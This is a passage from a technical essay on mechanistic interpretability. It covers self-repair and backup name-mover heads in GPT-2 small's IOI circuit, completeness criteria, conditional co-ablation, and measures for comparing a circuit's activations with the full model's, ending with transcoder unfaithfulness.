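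Measuring direct effects in the intact model avoids the problem, because without an ablation there is nothing to repair. But a direct effect leaves out how later components respond. In the erasure example above, the early component has a direct effect of 5 but no influence on the final output, so ablation measures its influence more accurately. When the two measures disagree, a researcher has to examine the later components to find out why.

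The opposite mistake is to assume that if a network's output is unchanged, its mechanism is too. After Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary" and its output was roughly unchanged, but it now relied on other heads to copy the name and on weaker suppression of it.

This matters for the standard circuit test, which ablates everything outside the proposed circuit. Any head inside the circuit that responds to missing components will therefore do so during the test. Suppose a proposed circuit for IOI included the backup heads but left out the name movers. The test would ablate the name movers, the backups would start copying, and the circuit might well get a good score. It would fairly describe how GPT-2 small copies names without its name movers, but the intact model uses a different mechanism.

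Output can be misleading in the same way when components are only damaged. Engineers often store a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, and usually judge the result by benchmark scores. Gupta and colleagues deliberately used crude rounding on the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M. The heads' direct effect fell by 1.70 logits, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54, less than a third as much.

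### Why self-repair exists

It is odd that a network can compensate for losing a component, since nobody ablates components in normal use. Wang and colleagues suggested that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off a random share of a network's activations at each step. A network that relied on one head for an important job would do badly whenever dropout disabled that head, so training would favour having a backup.

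Dropout cannot be the whole explanation for self-repair, because Chinchilla 7B shows self-repair despite training without dropout. McGrath and colleagues say this disproves the hypothesis, but dropout may still have strengthened self-repair in GPT-2. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models, which also trained without dropout. But those models, unlike GPT-2, have separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of dropout.

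A better test would compare models that differ only in dropout. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes suitable ones, including Pythia models of two sizes with dropout rates of 0, 10% and 30%. The models without dropout did best on the abilities it measured, but it did not examine self-repair. It also notes that recent open models such as LLaMA do not report using dropout. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in Llama-7B, so self-repair has evidently not disappeared with dropout.

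As an alternative to the dropout hypothesis, McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent sometimes breaks a component during training, so the network would benefit from backups even if nobody deliberately switched components off. They call this "natural dropout". They provide no evidence that components break during training or that backups develop in response, and testing the conjecture would require both.

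Alternatively, self-repair may be a side effect of things that networks do for other reasons. This is clearly true of the LayerNorm part, which follows from the arithmetic of rescaling. It is also plausible for copy suppression, which is useful in the intact model. McDougall and colleagues found that removing the direct effect of head 10.7 changed GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident, so the head may exist to moderate the model's predictions. They caution that this benefit could be incidental, and that the head may instead have formed to correct naive copying by earlier layers.

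Gupta and colleagues have some evidence for the second idea. They calculated what the logit difference would be if each Pythia model stopped after a given layer. In the four smaller models, the difference rose above its final value and then fell, as if later layers were correcting an exaggerated prediction. In the two largest, it peaked at the output. In four of the models, which they also followed through training, the strength of copy suppression broadly tracked the size of this overshoot. That fits the view that suppression develops to correct the overshoot, but they did not intervene on either to test this.

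Neither calibration nor rescaling explains why backup name movers start copying. Rushing and Nanda discuss a more general idea, the iterative inference hypothesis, which says that each layer refines a provisional answer held in the residual stream. Several heads might then be able to do the same job, and the first to do it would also signal that it was done. Ablating that head would remove the signal, so a later head would do the job instead.

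There is some direct support for this. Rushing and Nanda fed a head's own output back into its input. The direct effect shrank in some heads, as expected if the output also signals that the task is done, but grew in others. They also report that backup name movers sometimes copy names on ordinary text with nothing ablated, and that these heads start copying on IOI prompts when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. So the "backup" heads may be ordinary name movers that don't copy on IOI prompts because other heads have already copied the name. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* goes further and argues that compensation is already at work in the intact model.

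Rushing and Nanda also list evidence against iterative inference as a general account. The route through the S-inhibition heads to the name movers is a chain of specialised steps, which doesn't look like each layer refining a prediction. They add, from informal observation, that previous token heads and induction heads do not seem to have backups.

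## Redundant routes and incomplete circuits

A network with backup heads has more than one route to the same output. A circuit that includes only one of these routes can match the model's outputs perfectly and still leave out part of how the model works. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use logic gates to work out when this happens. They classify the connections into a component by how that component combines its inputs. An AND gate responds only if all its inputs are present, an OR gate needs just one, and in an ADDER gate every input adds its own share to the response.

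Chen and colleagues built all three gates in a tiny transformer with two attention heads, $A_1$ and $A_2$. Each head outputs 0 when ablated and 1 otherwise, except that $A_2$ normally outputs 1.5 in the ADDER version. A later component adds the two outputs to get $x$, then computes $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ in the AND gate, $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$ in the OR gate and $\text{ReLU}(x)$ in the ADDER gate, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0.

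| Gate | Both heads intact | Only $A_1$ intact | Only $A_2$ intact | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

In the OR gate, ablating either head alone has no effect. A circuit that contains only $A_1$ and the later component therefore outputs 1, like the full model, and has a faithfulness score of 1. But if a researcher ablates $A_1$ in both systems, the circuit outputs 0 while the full model still outputs 1, because it has $A_2$.

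### What noising and denoising miss

Heimersheim and Nanda described two cases, the OR gate and the AND gate. When inputs are tested one at a time, noising misses both inputs of an OR gate because the other input is still present, and denoising misses both inputs of an AND gate because the other input is still missing. Either method finds the inputs of an ADDER gate.

Most automatic searches use noising, and they differ in how much of an OR gate they recover. ACDC tests edges one at a time, with those it has already rejected still ablated. If it ablates $A_1$ first, the output does not change, so it rejects $A_1$. Ablating $A_2$ then reduces the output to 0, so it keeps $A_2$. If it starts with $A_2$, it keeps $A_1$ instead. Edge Pruning also keeps one of the two, and which one depends on its initial values in training. EAP, a simpler relative of EAP-IG, uses gradients to estimate the effect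 of each edge while all the others are intact. With both heads active, the OR gate's output is flat, so the gradient is zero and EAP finds neither head.

Two runs of the same search can therefore produce different circuits that match the model's outputs equally well. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair disagreed. When the searches combined noising and denoising, the circuits were more consistent for all three methods. For Edge Pruning circuits with 5,000 edges on IOI, pairs disagreed on about 510 fewer edges on average.

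Chen and colleagues also use the two kinds of search to identify the gates. They label an edge as AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. This works only if the two searches are equally strict. If the noising circuit were much larger, for example, it would contain many ADDER edges that the denoising circuit left out, and the method would mislabel them as AND. They try to avoid this by giving both circuits the same number of edges.

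To check the labels on GPT-2 small, they removed either one or two edges leading into the same component. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, but removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. Removing a single OR edge had little effect, but this only weakly supports the label, because they had labelled an edge OR only if noising failed to find it.

The gates match the known roles of the IOI heads fairly well. An OR gate nearly always takes its inputs from heads of the same class, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head, while an AND gate usually combines heads of different classes. The three name movers form an ADDER gate at the output, although ablating all three barely lowers the logit difference. These results are compatible because the gate describes how the output combines what it receives, and backup heads change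 what they send after the ablation.

Chen and colleagues say that any circuit can be broken down into these three gates. That seems too strong, because none of the gates includes NOT. System 1 needed NOT to compute XOR, and the IOI circuit depends on heads that inhibit other heads.

### The completeness criterion

Wang and colleagues recognised in 2022 that redundancy can hide part of a mechanism. They imagined a model that runs two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, in parallel and combines their results with OR. Either circuit alone would be faithful, but an explanation should include both because the model uses both.

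They therefore proposed a test called completeness. Let $F(C)$ be the circuit's average logit difference, and let $C \setminus K$ be the circuit after a researcher has also ablated a set of its heads, $K$. The circuit is complete if the incompleteness score

$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

is small for every subset $K$ of $C$. When $K$ is empty, this is just the gap between the circuit's logit difference and the model's. When $K$ is the whole of $C_1$, the circuit $C_1$ has nothing left, but the model still has $C_2$ and the score is large. Completeness is thus a kind of intervention match, in which the interventions are ablations of parts of the circuit.

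Checking every subset is impractical because a circuit of 26 heads has $2^{26}$ subsets, about 67 million, and each one requires running both the circuit and the model on many prompts. Wang and colleagues instead drew some subsets at random, used whole classes of heads for others, and searched for bad cases by adding one head at a time. The random subsets and whole classes all gave small scores, but the search found scores of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's logit difference.

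The subsets from the search mixed heads from several classes. One contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. The subsets show that the circuit is incomplete, but Wang and colleagues could not tell from them what was missing.

The easier tests did detect the missing backups. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit with no backup or negative name movers, and it was about as faithful as the full one. But when they ablated random subsets or whole classes, the model did much better than this simpler circuit. The search for bad cases found similarly large scores for both circuits, so adding the backups fixed only the most obvious gaps.

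Some of those backups matter very little. Wang and colleagues also required every head in the circuit to have a noticeable effect once some other heads had been removed. For backup head 9.0, they had to remove the name movers and negative name movers first, and ablating it then lowered the logit difference by only 0.04.

#### Removing the whole circuit

Later researchers have often replaced the search over subsets with a single test, which Chen and colleagues also use. They ablate the entire circuit in the full model and check that the model can no longer do the task. A circuit that contains only one input of an OR gate fails this test, because the other input preserves the behaviour. But a circuit with only one input of an AND gate passes even though it is also incomplete, because removing that input disables the gate.

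The smallest circuit that passes this test has every OR and ADDER input but only one input from each AND gate, while the smallest faithful circuit has every AND and ADDER input but only one from each OR gate. Only a circuit that passes both tests includes all the inputs, and even then the tests would not show which computation those inputs carry out.

Chen and colleagues compared circuits on IOI and two other tasks, at six sizes from 100 to 5,000 edges. Ablating a circuit found by combining noising and denoising did more damage than ablating one of the same size found by noising alone. The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits for ACDC and Edge Pruning, and clearly more faithful for EAP. They concede that similar faithfulness makes it hard to show a practical advantage. Greater damage is also ambiguous, because a circuit can include components that the model needs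 for almost any task, as Li and Subramani found with MLP layers.

Another approach is to remove a circuit and search the rest of the model for a second one. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) tried this in four models with circuits for animacy, the distinction between animate and inanimate things. An EAP-IG search of the remaining edges found almost nothing that could do the task. This is evidence against a compact backup, since removing the first route should make a second one necessary, and so easier for noising to find. It does not rule out redundancy spread over many edges, or a backup that a different search objective might find.

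### Finding backups by removing what they back up

*Conditional Co-Ablation* uses a more targeted search. A researcher first chooses a primary set $S$, such as the three name movers, then looks for heads that become more important once $S$ is removed.

For each candidate head $u$, it measures two changes in the model's logits. The first, $\delta z_u$, is the change from ablating $u$ in the intact model. The second, $\delta z_{u|S}$, is the change from ablating $u$ when $S$ is already ablated. The score is the growth in the size of the change:

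$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

To compute $\mathcal{E}(v)$ for a change $v$, let $p_i$ be the intact model's probability for token $i$, and $\bar v$ the average logit change weighted by these probabilities. Then

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \text{average over prompts of } \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2$$

This measure is unaffected by a shift that changes all logits equally, and it gives more weight to tokens to which the model assigns higher probability. It can be computed without specifying which name is correct. A head that matters equally before and after $S$ is removed scores zero, however important it is.

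#### Why a dormant backup is hard to see

The paper proves that some measurements on the intact model cannot distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from a useless head. The proof uses a small example. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is ablated, and let the model's logits be

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[q + (1-q)\,a_b\big]\,w$$

where $a_b$ is the backup's activation and $w$ is a fixed change in the logits that favours the right answer. A useless head, $n$, does not appear in the formula at all. Both heads have an activation of 1.

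When $q$ is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever the backup does, so ablating either the backup or $n$ changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to either head's activation is zero. When $q$ is 0, the bracket equals $a_b$, so the backup supplies all of $w$. Ablating the backup then removes the answer, while ablating $n$ still changes nothing. Any score based on a head's activation, gradient and individual ablation effect in the intact model must therefore give the two heads the same value, but conditional co-ablation gives only the backup a positive score.

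The result applies only to a perfectly dormant backup and to those three measurements of one head at a time. A researcher could still find a backup in the intact model by examining the head's weights, what it attends to, or how its activity varies with that of other heads.

The second theoretical result is that the extra ablation measures a sum of interactions between heads. The pairwise interaction between two heads is the difference between the effect of ablating them together and the sum of their separate effects. Larger groups have further interactions that the smaller groups do not account for. Removing $S$ changes a head's effect by exactly the sum of all its interactions with members of $S$, individually and in groups. With three name movers, each candidate has seven such interactions: three with single name movers, three with pairs and one with all three.

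Conditional co-ablation gives this sum without measuring the seven terms separately, though terms with opposite signs can cancel. On IOI, a version that used only the pairwise terms was nearly as accurate but needed twice as many runs. The decomposition is an algebraic identity that holds for any model, so it does not show that a head with a high score is a backup.

#### The IOI results

GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 2.57 on the IOI prompts in this experiment. The researchers compared the damage from ablating each group of heads at once with the total damage from ablating the same heads one at a time.

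| Heads ablated | Sum of separate falls in logit difference | Fall when ablated together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating all eleven heads together reduced the logit difference almost twice as much as expected from the separate effects, as one would expect if either group could partly replace the other. About half of the original logit difference remained, so other heads can also sustain the behaviour.

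The eight backups that Wang and colleagues had listed did only part of the compensating. After the name movers were removed, the direct effect of these backups rose by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68, while that of the remaining 133 heads rose by 1.17, from −0.77 to 0.39.

The main test was whether the score could find the eight listed backups among 141 candidates, measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941. The best of the standard attribution methods run on the intact model scored 0.665, and measuring the heads' importance only after the ablation scored 0.758. Comparing the intact and ablated states therefore identified the backups better than measuring the ablated state alone.

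Only four of the eight backups were among the method's top eight. With so few backups to find, a ranking can have a high AUC and still contain mistakes at the top. Some rankings also scored well without an ablation. Ranking heads by how closely their activity followed that of the name movers scored 0.93, and ranking them by attention to the correct name scored 0.96, although the attention ranking requires knowing what name movers do. It is therefore a little misleading to describe the gap between 0.941 and 0.665 as the difference between using and not using an ablation.

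To check that the result depended on the name movers, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. When each of these sets replaced the name movers as the primary set, the average AUC was about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. This is good evidence that the method detects a specific relationship between heads, rather than just picking heads that respond to any disturbance. But it also means the method depends on choosing the right primary set. One name mover alone gave an AUC of 0.94, while adding four unrelated heads to the correct three lowered it to 0.74.

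A further experiment tested whether the selected heads contribute to the repair. The researchers ablated the name movers while holding the method's top eight heads at the outputs they had before the ablation. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight listed backups and an average of 0.27 for random heads. The selected heads probably include some that help with the repair but are missing from the original list of backups.

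#### Completing the circuit

The researchers then added the top eight heads to a version of the IOI circuit that lacked backups. To measure incompleteness, they ablated the name movers in both the circuit and the full model and took the gap between the two resulting falls in logit difference. Adding the eight heads reduced this gap from 0.47 to 0.24. The gap was 0.50 with random heads added instead, and 0.30 with the eight listed backups.

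This test is much easier to pass than the criterion Wang and colleagues proposed, because it uses a single choice of $K$. It also compares the falls in logit difference rather than the logit differences themselves, so a circuit that is wrong by the same amount before and after the ablation gets a perfect score.

A researcher can get a low score without finding the right heads. Choosing the eight heads with the largest effects after the ablation gave an even lower score, 0.18, although only one of them was a listed backup. The researchers therefore compared the effects of ablating each selection together with the name movers. For their own selection, the logit difference was on average 0.99 away from its value when they ablated the listed backups instead. For random heads the gap was 1.24, so the selected heads were closer, but not a close match. The selected heads did better on the full set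 of output probabilities, with a KL divergence from the listed backups' result of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for random heads.

#### Other models

No other model has a comparable list of known backups. The researchers tested the method more widely on induction in eight models from six families, including Pythia, Gemma, Qwen and Llama. In each model they took the four strongest induction heads as the primary set, let the method choose ten more heads, and ablated all fourteen. The model's ability to continue a repeated sequence fell 1.9 to 22.5 times as much as it did when the ten extra heads were chosen at random.

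The method beat random selection in all eight models, but a simple ranking by individual ablation beat it in three of them, and a gradient method did slightly better on average. Any selection that damages induction scores well on this test, whether or not the heads are backups. A separate experiment in GPT-2 small measured repair more directly, by holding each head in turn at its output in the intact model. The method's scores correlated positively with repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

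Other researchers have also documented redundancy in Llama-2 7B, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes.

### Whether backups belong in the explanation

*Conditional Co-Ablation* concludes that an explanation of a self-repairing model must include how some components take over when others fail. Someone who only wants to know how the intact model completes "John gave a drink to" could reasonably disagree.

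Wang and colleagues say that backup name movers do not normally move the name to the output. A component that plays no part in a given run is not a cause of that run's output. Similarly, if a hospital's mains power never failed yesterday, an account of where its electricity came from that day can leave out the emergency generator.

The OR example is compatible with this view. Wang and colleagues want the explanation to include both circuits because the model uses both. That is true if both circuits run on every prompt, but not if one is a backup that runs only when the other fails. The completeness criterion treats these cases alike, because in both the model still performs the task after one circuit is ablated. A researcher has to look at the intact model's activations to tell them apart.

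There is also no obvious place to stop adding backups. GPT-2 small keeps about half its logit difference after losing the name movers and all eight listed backups, so a third group of heads must matter once the first two are gone. If the explanation has to cover every possible ablation, it may end up including most of the model. It would then no longer identify which parts normally produce the behaviour.

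The best argument for including backups is that people use circuits to predict what ablation will do. A reader told that the three name movers cause the behaviour will naturally expect it to stop without them, but in GPT-2 small it doesn't. An engineer who wanted to remove a harmful ability could ablate an entire circuit that omits the backups and find the ability still there, even if the circuit correctly described the intact model.

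The line between normal and damaged operation may not be sharp either. With the name movers intact, ablating a backup lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.047. This effect grew to 0.062 when the researchers reduced the name movers' output by only a quarter, and it rose steadily with further reductions, reaching 0.104 at full ablation. If the name movers' output varies this much between ordinary prompts, the backups may adjust to it in normal use, though the experiment did not test that. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that compensation is already at work in the intact model. If so, an account of normal operation would have to include it anyway.

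I would not require every circuit to include its backups, but a researcher who leaves them out should claim only to explain the intact model, and should not use the circuit to predict the effects of ablation. Even that claim is hard to defend for the IOI circuit, because the eight backups have a direct effect of 0.57 in the intact model, and ablating them alone lowers the logit difference by 0.30, slightly more than ablating the three name movers does.

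## Comparing intermediate activations in the circuit and the full network

Researchers can test directly whether a circuit's activations match the full model's. For example, on the same prompt, name mover head 9.9 should attend to roughly the same tokens in both and add a similar vector to the residual stream.

### Running the comparison

The procedure adds little to the ordinary circuit test:

1. Run the full model on a set of prompts and save the activations of all the components that belong to the circuit.
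2. Ablate the complement, run the circuit on the same prompts and save the same activations.
3. Align the token positions. For a single prompt they correspond automatically, but averaging over prompts of different lengths requires positions defined by role, such as S2 and END. If the circuit includes a head at only one position, compare it only there.
4. Measure the distance between the two activations for each component, position and prompt.
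5. Compare these distances with baselines.

The choice of positions at which activations are compared can make a circuit seem to match the full network better than it does. In the main task of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the model has to copy a token from earlier in a sequence. The clean and corrupted prompts are identical until the repeated part begins, so substituting activations from the corrupted prompt changes nothing before that point. An average over all positions would therefore include many where the circuit's activations necessarily match the model's.

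A distance of, say, 0.3 means little without baselines. One baseline is the fully ablated model, which gives the distance for a component whose output carries no information about the prompt. Another is a random circuit of the same size, which shows how much agreement to expect from an arbitrary subnetwork. The random circuit has to include the component being compared, so the researcher picks only the other components at random.

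A third baseline is the variation between inputs. IOI prompts share templates, so a head may produce nearly the same output on all of them. The circuit's activation on a prompt should at least be closer to the model's activation on that prompt than to the model's activations on other prompts.

### What to compare

The residual stream seems the natural thing to compare because it contains everything the model has computed so far. But ablation changes it directly. Let $C_j(x)$ and $M_j(x)$ be the outputs of component $j$ in the circuit and the full model, and $\tilde{c}_j$ the substitute for an ablated output. At any given position, the difference between the two streams is

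$$r_C(x) - r_M(x) = \sum_{j \in C}\big(C_j(x) - M_j(x)\big) + \sum_{j \notin C}\big(\tilde{c}_j - M_j(x)\big)$$

where both sums cover only earlier components. The second sum is the ablation itself. It is generally not zero, even when every component of the circuit takes exactly its original value. For a circuit as small as the manual IOI circuit, the second sum covers nearly all the attention-head outputs. Anyone who counted that as a mismatch would have to reject almost any small circuit.

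The streams can also look too similar. Both contain the same embedding, and in the IOI test all the MLP layers keep running, so some of the similarity would be there even if the circuit were wrong.

It is better to compare the outputs of the heads in the circuit, which the ablation affects only through their inputs. Attention patterns are useful too, because they show where a head gets its information. Comparing outputs alone could have missed the change in the weight-sparse pronoun circuit, where a head attended equally to every token but still passed on the right information.

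Even a head's output contains much information irrelevant to the task, so researchers can compare only its component along relevant directions. For a name mover, they might use the direction that raises the logit of "Mary" relative to "John". For an S-inhibition head, they would use the directions that the name movers' queries read. But if researchers choose these directions based on the explanation under test, they may miss what it leaves out. For example, directions chosen from the original IOI explanation could have missed the S-inhibition heads' response to the object in the sentence.

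### Five measures and what they ignore

**Variance-normalised squared error** compares the squared distance between circuit and model with the model's own variation across prompts:

$$\text{error}_k = \frac{\sum_x \lVert C_k(x) - M_k(x) \rVert^2}{\sum_x \lVert M_k(x) - \bar{M}_k \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{M}_k$ is the component's average activation in the full model. A perfect match gives 0, and always producing the average gives 1. A component that produced its output for a different prompt chosen at random would score about 2. The measure weights every direction equally, so it doesn't account for whether later components use the part that differs.

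**Cosine similarity** compares only direction:

$$\cos_k(x) = \frac{C_k(x) \cdot M_k(x)}{\lVert C_k(x) \rVert\, \lVert M_k(x) \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity ignores length, so a head that writes the right vector at a tenth of its normal strength gets a perfect score. If a head's output includes a large constant part, the similarity will be high even when everything that depends on the prompt is wrong. Subtracting the model's average activation from both vectors before comparing them helps with this second problem.

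**Difference in direct effect** measures what the component adds to the logit difference. Let $w$ be the unembedding vector of the correct name minus that of the wrong one, and let $S(x)$ and $S'(x)$ be the LayerNorm factors in the model and the circuit. Then

$$\Delta_k(x) = \frac{w \cdot C_k(x)}{S'(x)} - \frac{w \cdot M_k(x)}{S(x)}$$

This measure is easy to interpret because it is in logits, but it leaves out a component's effects through later components, which are most of what an S-inhibition head contributes.

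**Attention-pattern distance** compares how a head distributes its attention from a given position. If $A^C_i$ and $A^M_i$ are the weights on position $i$ in the circuit and the model,

$$d_{\text{att}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \big|A^C_i - A^M_i\big|$$

The distance between two attention patterns is the share of attention that would have to move to make them equal. Suppose a head gives 45% of its attention to each of two names in the full model, but 5% to one and 85% to the other in the circuit, with the remaining 10% unchanged. The distance is then 0.4. It doesn't measure what the head copies from the tokens it attends to.

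**Centred kernel alignment (CKA)** compares how two systems arrange a whole set of inputs. Let $X$ hold the model's activations, with one row per prompt, and $Y$ the circuit's. After subtracting the average of each column,

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F\, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. CKA ignores rotation, reflection and uniform scaling, which is useful for comparing separately trained networks, whose axes have no reason to line up. A circuit shares its axes with the full model, and its later components read particular directions. Rotating a head's output could ruin the computation while leaving CKA at 1.

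The table shows how the measures respond to three changes in a head's output, ignoring any change in the LayerNorm factor. In all three cases the head's attention pattern could stay the same.

| Change to the head's output in the circuit | Normalised squared error | Cosine similarity | Difference in direct effect | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved on every prompt | At least 0.25 | 1 | Half the original direct effect | 1 |
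| Reversed on every prompt | At least 4 | −1 | Twice the original direct effect | 1 |
| Large constant added that affects neither name's logit directly | Large | Usually lower | 0 | 1 |

A reversed name mover would lower the logit of the name it is supposed to copy, and CKA would not register the change.

### Three heads with the right total

Suppose three heads account for a model's entire logit difference. A researcher proposes a circuit with only the first two and ablates the third so that it contributes nothing.

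| Head | Contribution in the model | Contribution in the circuit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| Second | 1.5 | 1.8 | +0.3 |
| Third | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Total | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |

The circuit's faithfulness score is 1. But the absolute differences sum to 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.6, more than half the logit difference that the circuit is supposed to explain. The signed differences always add up to the gap between the two outputs, so they cancel whenever the outputs match.

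The researcher should report the omitted head separately. Its 0.5 results from leaving it out, while the other 1.1 comes from heads that are included in the circuit but behave differently there. The order of importance also changes, since the first head contributes most in the model and the second contributes most in the circuit.

Suppose the same two heads keep their original contributions of 2.0 and 1.5 in another circuit. The output is 3.5, and if the fully ablated model scores 0, the faithfulness score is about 1.17. The absolute differences sum to only 0.5, all from the omitted head. Choosing the circuit with a score closest to 1 would select the one in which both heads had changed.

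### Direct comparisons so far

Researchers usually evaluate circuits only by their outputs, as Arora and colleagues do. Nainani and colleagues noticed the change in head 8.6 because they compared attention head by head, but they did this for only one circuit in one model. There appears to be no systematic comparison of head outputs between circuits and full models across many tasks.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* makes the broadest direct comparison. The comparison covers 75 circuits that ACDC found for the copying task in five Pythia models, and uses CKA on the residual stream along with several other measures.

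| Pythia model | Edges in the circuit | Accuracy: model | Accuracy: circuit | KL divergence | Median CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 30.9% | 49.4% | 41.7% | 0.25 | At least 0.98 |
| 160M | 12.3% | 95.9% | 92.2% | 0.29 | At least 0.98 |
| 410M | 4.4% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 0.32 | At least 0.98 |
| 1B | 9.1% | 98.7% | 93.1% | 0.52 | At least 0.98 |
| 1.4B | 2.8% | 97.9% | 87.9% | 0.56 | 0.93 |

The study concludes that restricting a model to one of these circuits largely preserves the geometry of its representations. The CKA values support this, although they fell to about 0.88 for the largest model on prompts made of common tokens.

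Similar geometry is weaker evidence than a match between the activations themselves. CKA would not detect a rotation of the activations, and to judge a score of 0.98, we would need to know what random circuits of the same size score. CKA also seems rather insensitive here, since its median stayed at 0.98 or above from the smallest model to the 1B model while the KL divergence doubled.

The other measures also agreed well. The circuits preserved attention entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention. But two heads can have the same entropy and attend to different tokens. For example, a head that attends only to "Mary" and one that attends only to "John" both have zero entropy.

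The study also applied the unembedding to the residual stream after each layer, to see how early the model settles on its final prediction. The circuits and the full model differed on this by at most 5% of the model's depth, or just over one layer out of 24. This is a useful check on timing, but two different computations could settle on a prediction at the same layer.

### Training on outputs alone

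Stronger evidence that outputs leave the internals open comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are small networks trained to rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few directions, or features, from a large dictionary. A standard SAE learns to reconstruct the activations at one layer while using as few features as possible. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, also trained SAEs on the model's outputs. (This is a different Braun from the one behind the elephant networks.)

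Their end-to-end SAE does not have to reconstruct anything. They insert its output into the model in place of the original activations, let the remaining layers run with their weights frozen, and penalise the KL divergence from the original model's output probabilities. They recognised that the modified model might reach the same outputs by a different route, so they trained another version with an extra penalty on differences in later layers. If the SAE replaces the activations $a^{(l)}$ at layer $l$ of a model with $L$ layers, the loss is

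$$\mathcal{L} = \text{KL} + \text{sparsity penalty} + \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\lVert \hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)} \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{a}^{(k)}$ are the activations at layer $k$ with the SAE inserted, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the last term. Without that term, this is the loss for the end-to-end SAE.

The comparison covered three SAEs that each increased GPT-2 small's cross-entropy by about the same amount when inserted before layer 6. Cross-entropy measures prediction error, and it is 3.139 for the intact model.

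| SAE trained on | Increase in cross-entropy | Average number of active features | Activations at later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at layer 6 | 0.145 | 69.4 | Fairly close to the original |
| Outputs only | 0.144 | 27.5 | Much further away |
| Outputs and later activations | 0.125 | 36.8 | About as close as with the first SAE |

Training the SAE on outputs alone damaged the network's predictions almost exactly as much as standard training did and needed far fewer active features, but the squared error at every later layer was much larger. Adding the penalty on later activations removed most of the extra error. The SAE then needed about nine more active features than with output training alone, and the predictions were slightly better.

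Two SAEs trained only to match the network's outputs, with different random seeds, learned quite different features, whereas the other two methods gave similar features across seeds. Braun and colleagues take this as a sign that many sets of features can produce the same outputs through different computations.

An SAE has more freedom than a circuit because it can write new vectors into the model. But Edge Pruning also uses gradient descent to match the model's outputs, so in principle it faces the same problem. A circuit search could apply the same remedy by penalising differences from the full model in the activations of the components it keeps, though it would have to ignore the differences that ablation itself causes.

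### When every step matches

Penalizing differences between the circuit's activations and the full network's at each layer leaves much less room for a different mechanism. If two sorting programs have to hold the same list in memory after every step, they can hardly use different algorithms. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses this intuition to explain why transcoders are less free to diverge from the original mechanism than one might fear. A transcoder is a sparse network trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so that it can replace the layer. Olah then constructs a case where a transcoder still uses a different mechanism from the layer it replaces.

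*Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives some support to the intuition. In its transformer, each MLP output is by design a sum of a few known vectors. A transcoder, which has to reproduce the step from input to output, recovered those vectors better than an SAE, which only had to reconstruct the output. The average cosine similarity to the true vectors was 52.6% higher for the transcoder. A single comparison in a specially built network shows only that matching the whole step can help.

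#### The absolute-value model

The layer in Olah's example computes the absolute value of each of its inputs, using two neurons for each:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs learns almost exactly these neurons. Olah then adds one special input to the training data, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, and repeats it many times. The layer treats $p$ like any other input, but the transcoder develops what Olah calls a datapoint feature:

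$$y = p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

Suppose, for example, that $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$. On the input $p$, the product $p \cdot x$ is 3, so the feature has an activation of 1 and outputs $p$, the correct answer. If only one or two of the first three inputs are above zero, the product is at most 2 and the feature stays off.

The sparsity penalty encourages this because one active feature replaces three. Olah found that memorisation depended on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty. When $p$ made up 5% of the training data, the datapoint feature appeared, and the ordinary features for the first three inputs shifted so that they were inactive on $p$.

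In the example above, the transcoder matches the layer's input and output perfectly on $p$ but calculates the output differently. If the first input falls from 1 to 0.9, the real layer outputs 0.9, 1 and 1. The transcoder's datapoint feature outputs 0.9 for all three, because it depends on the sum of the inputs.

#### Jacobian matching

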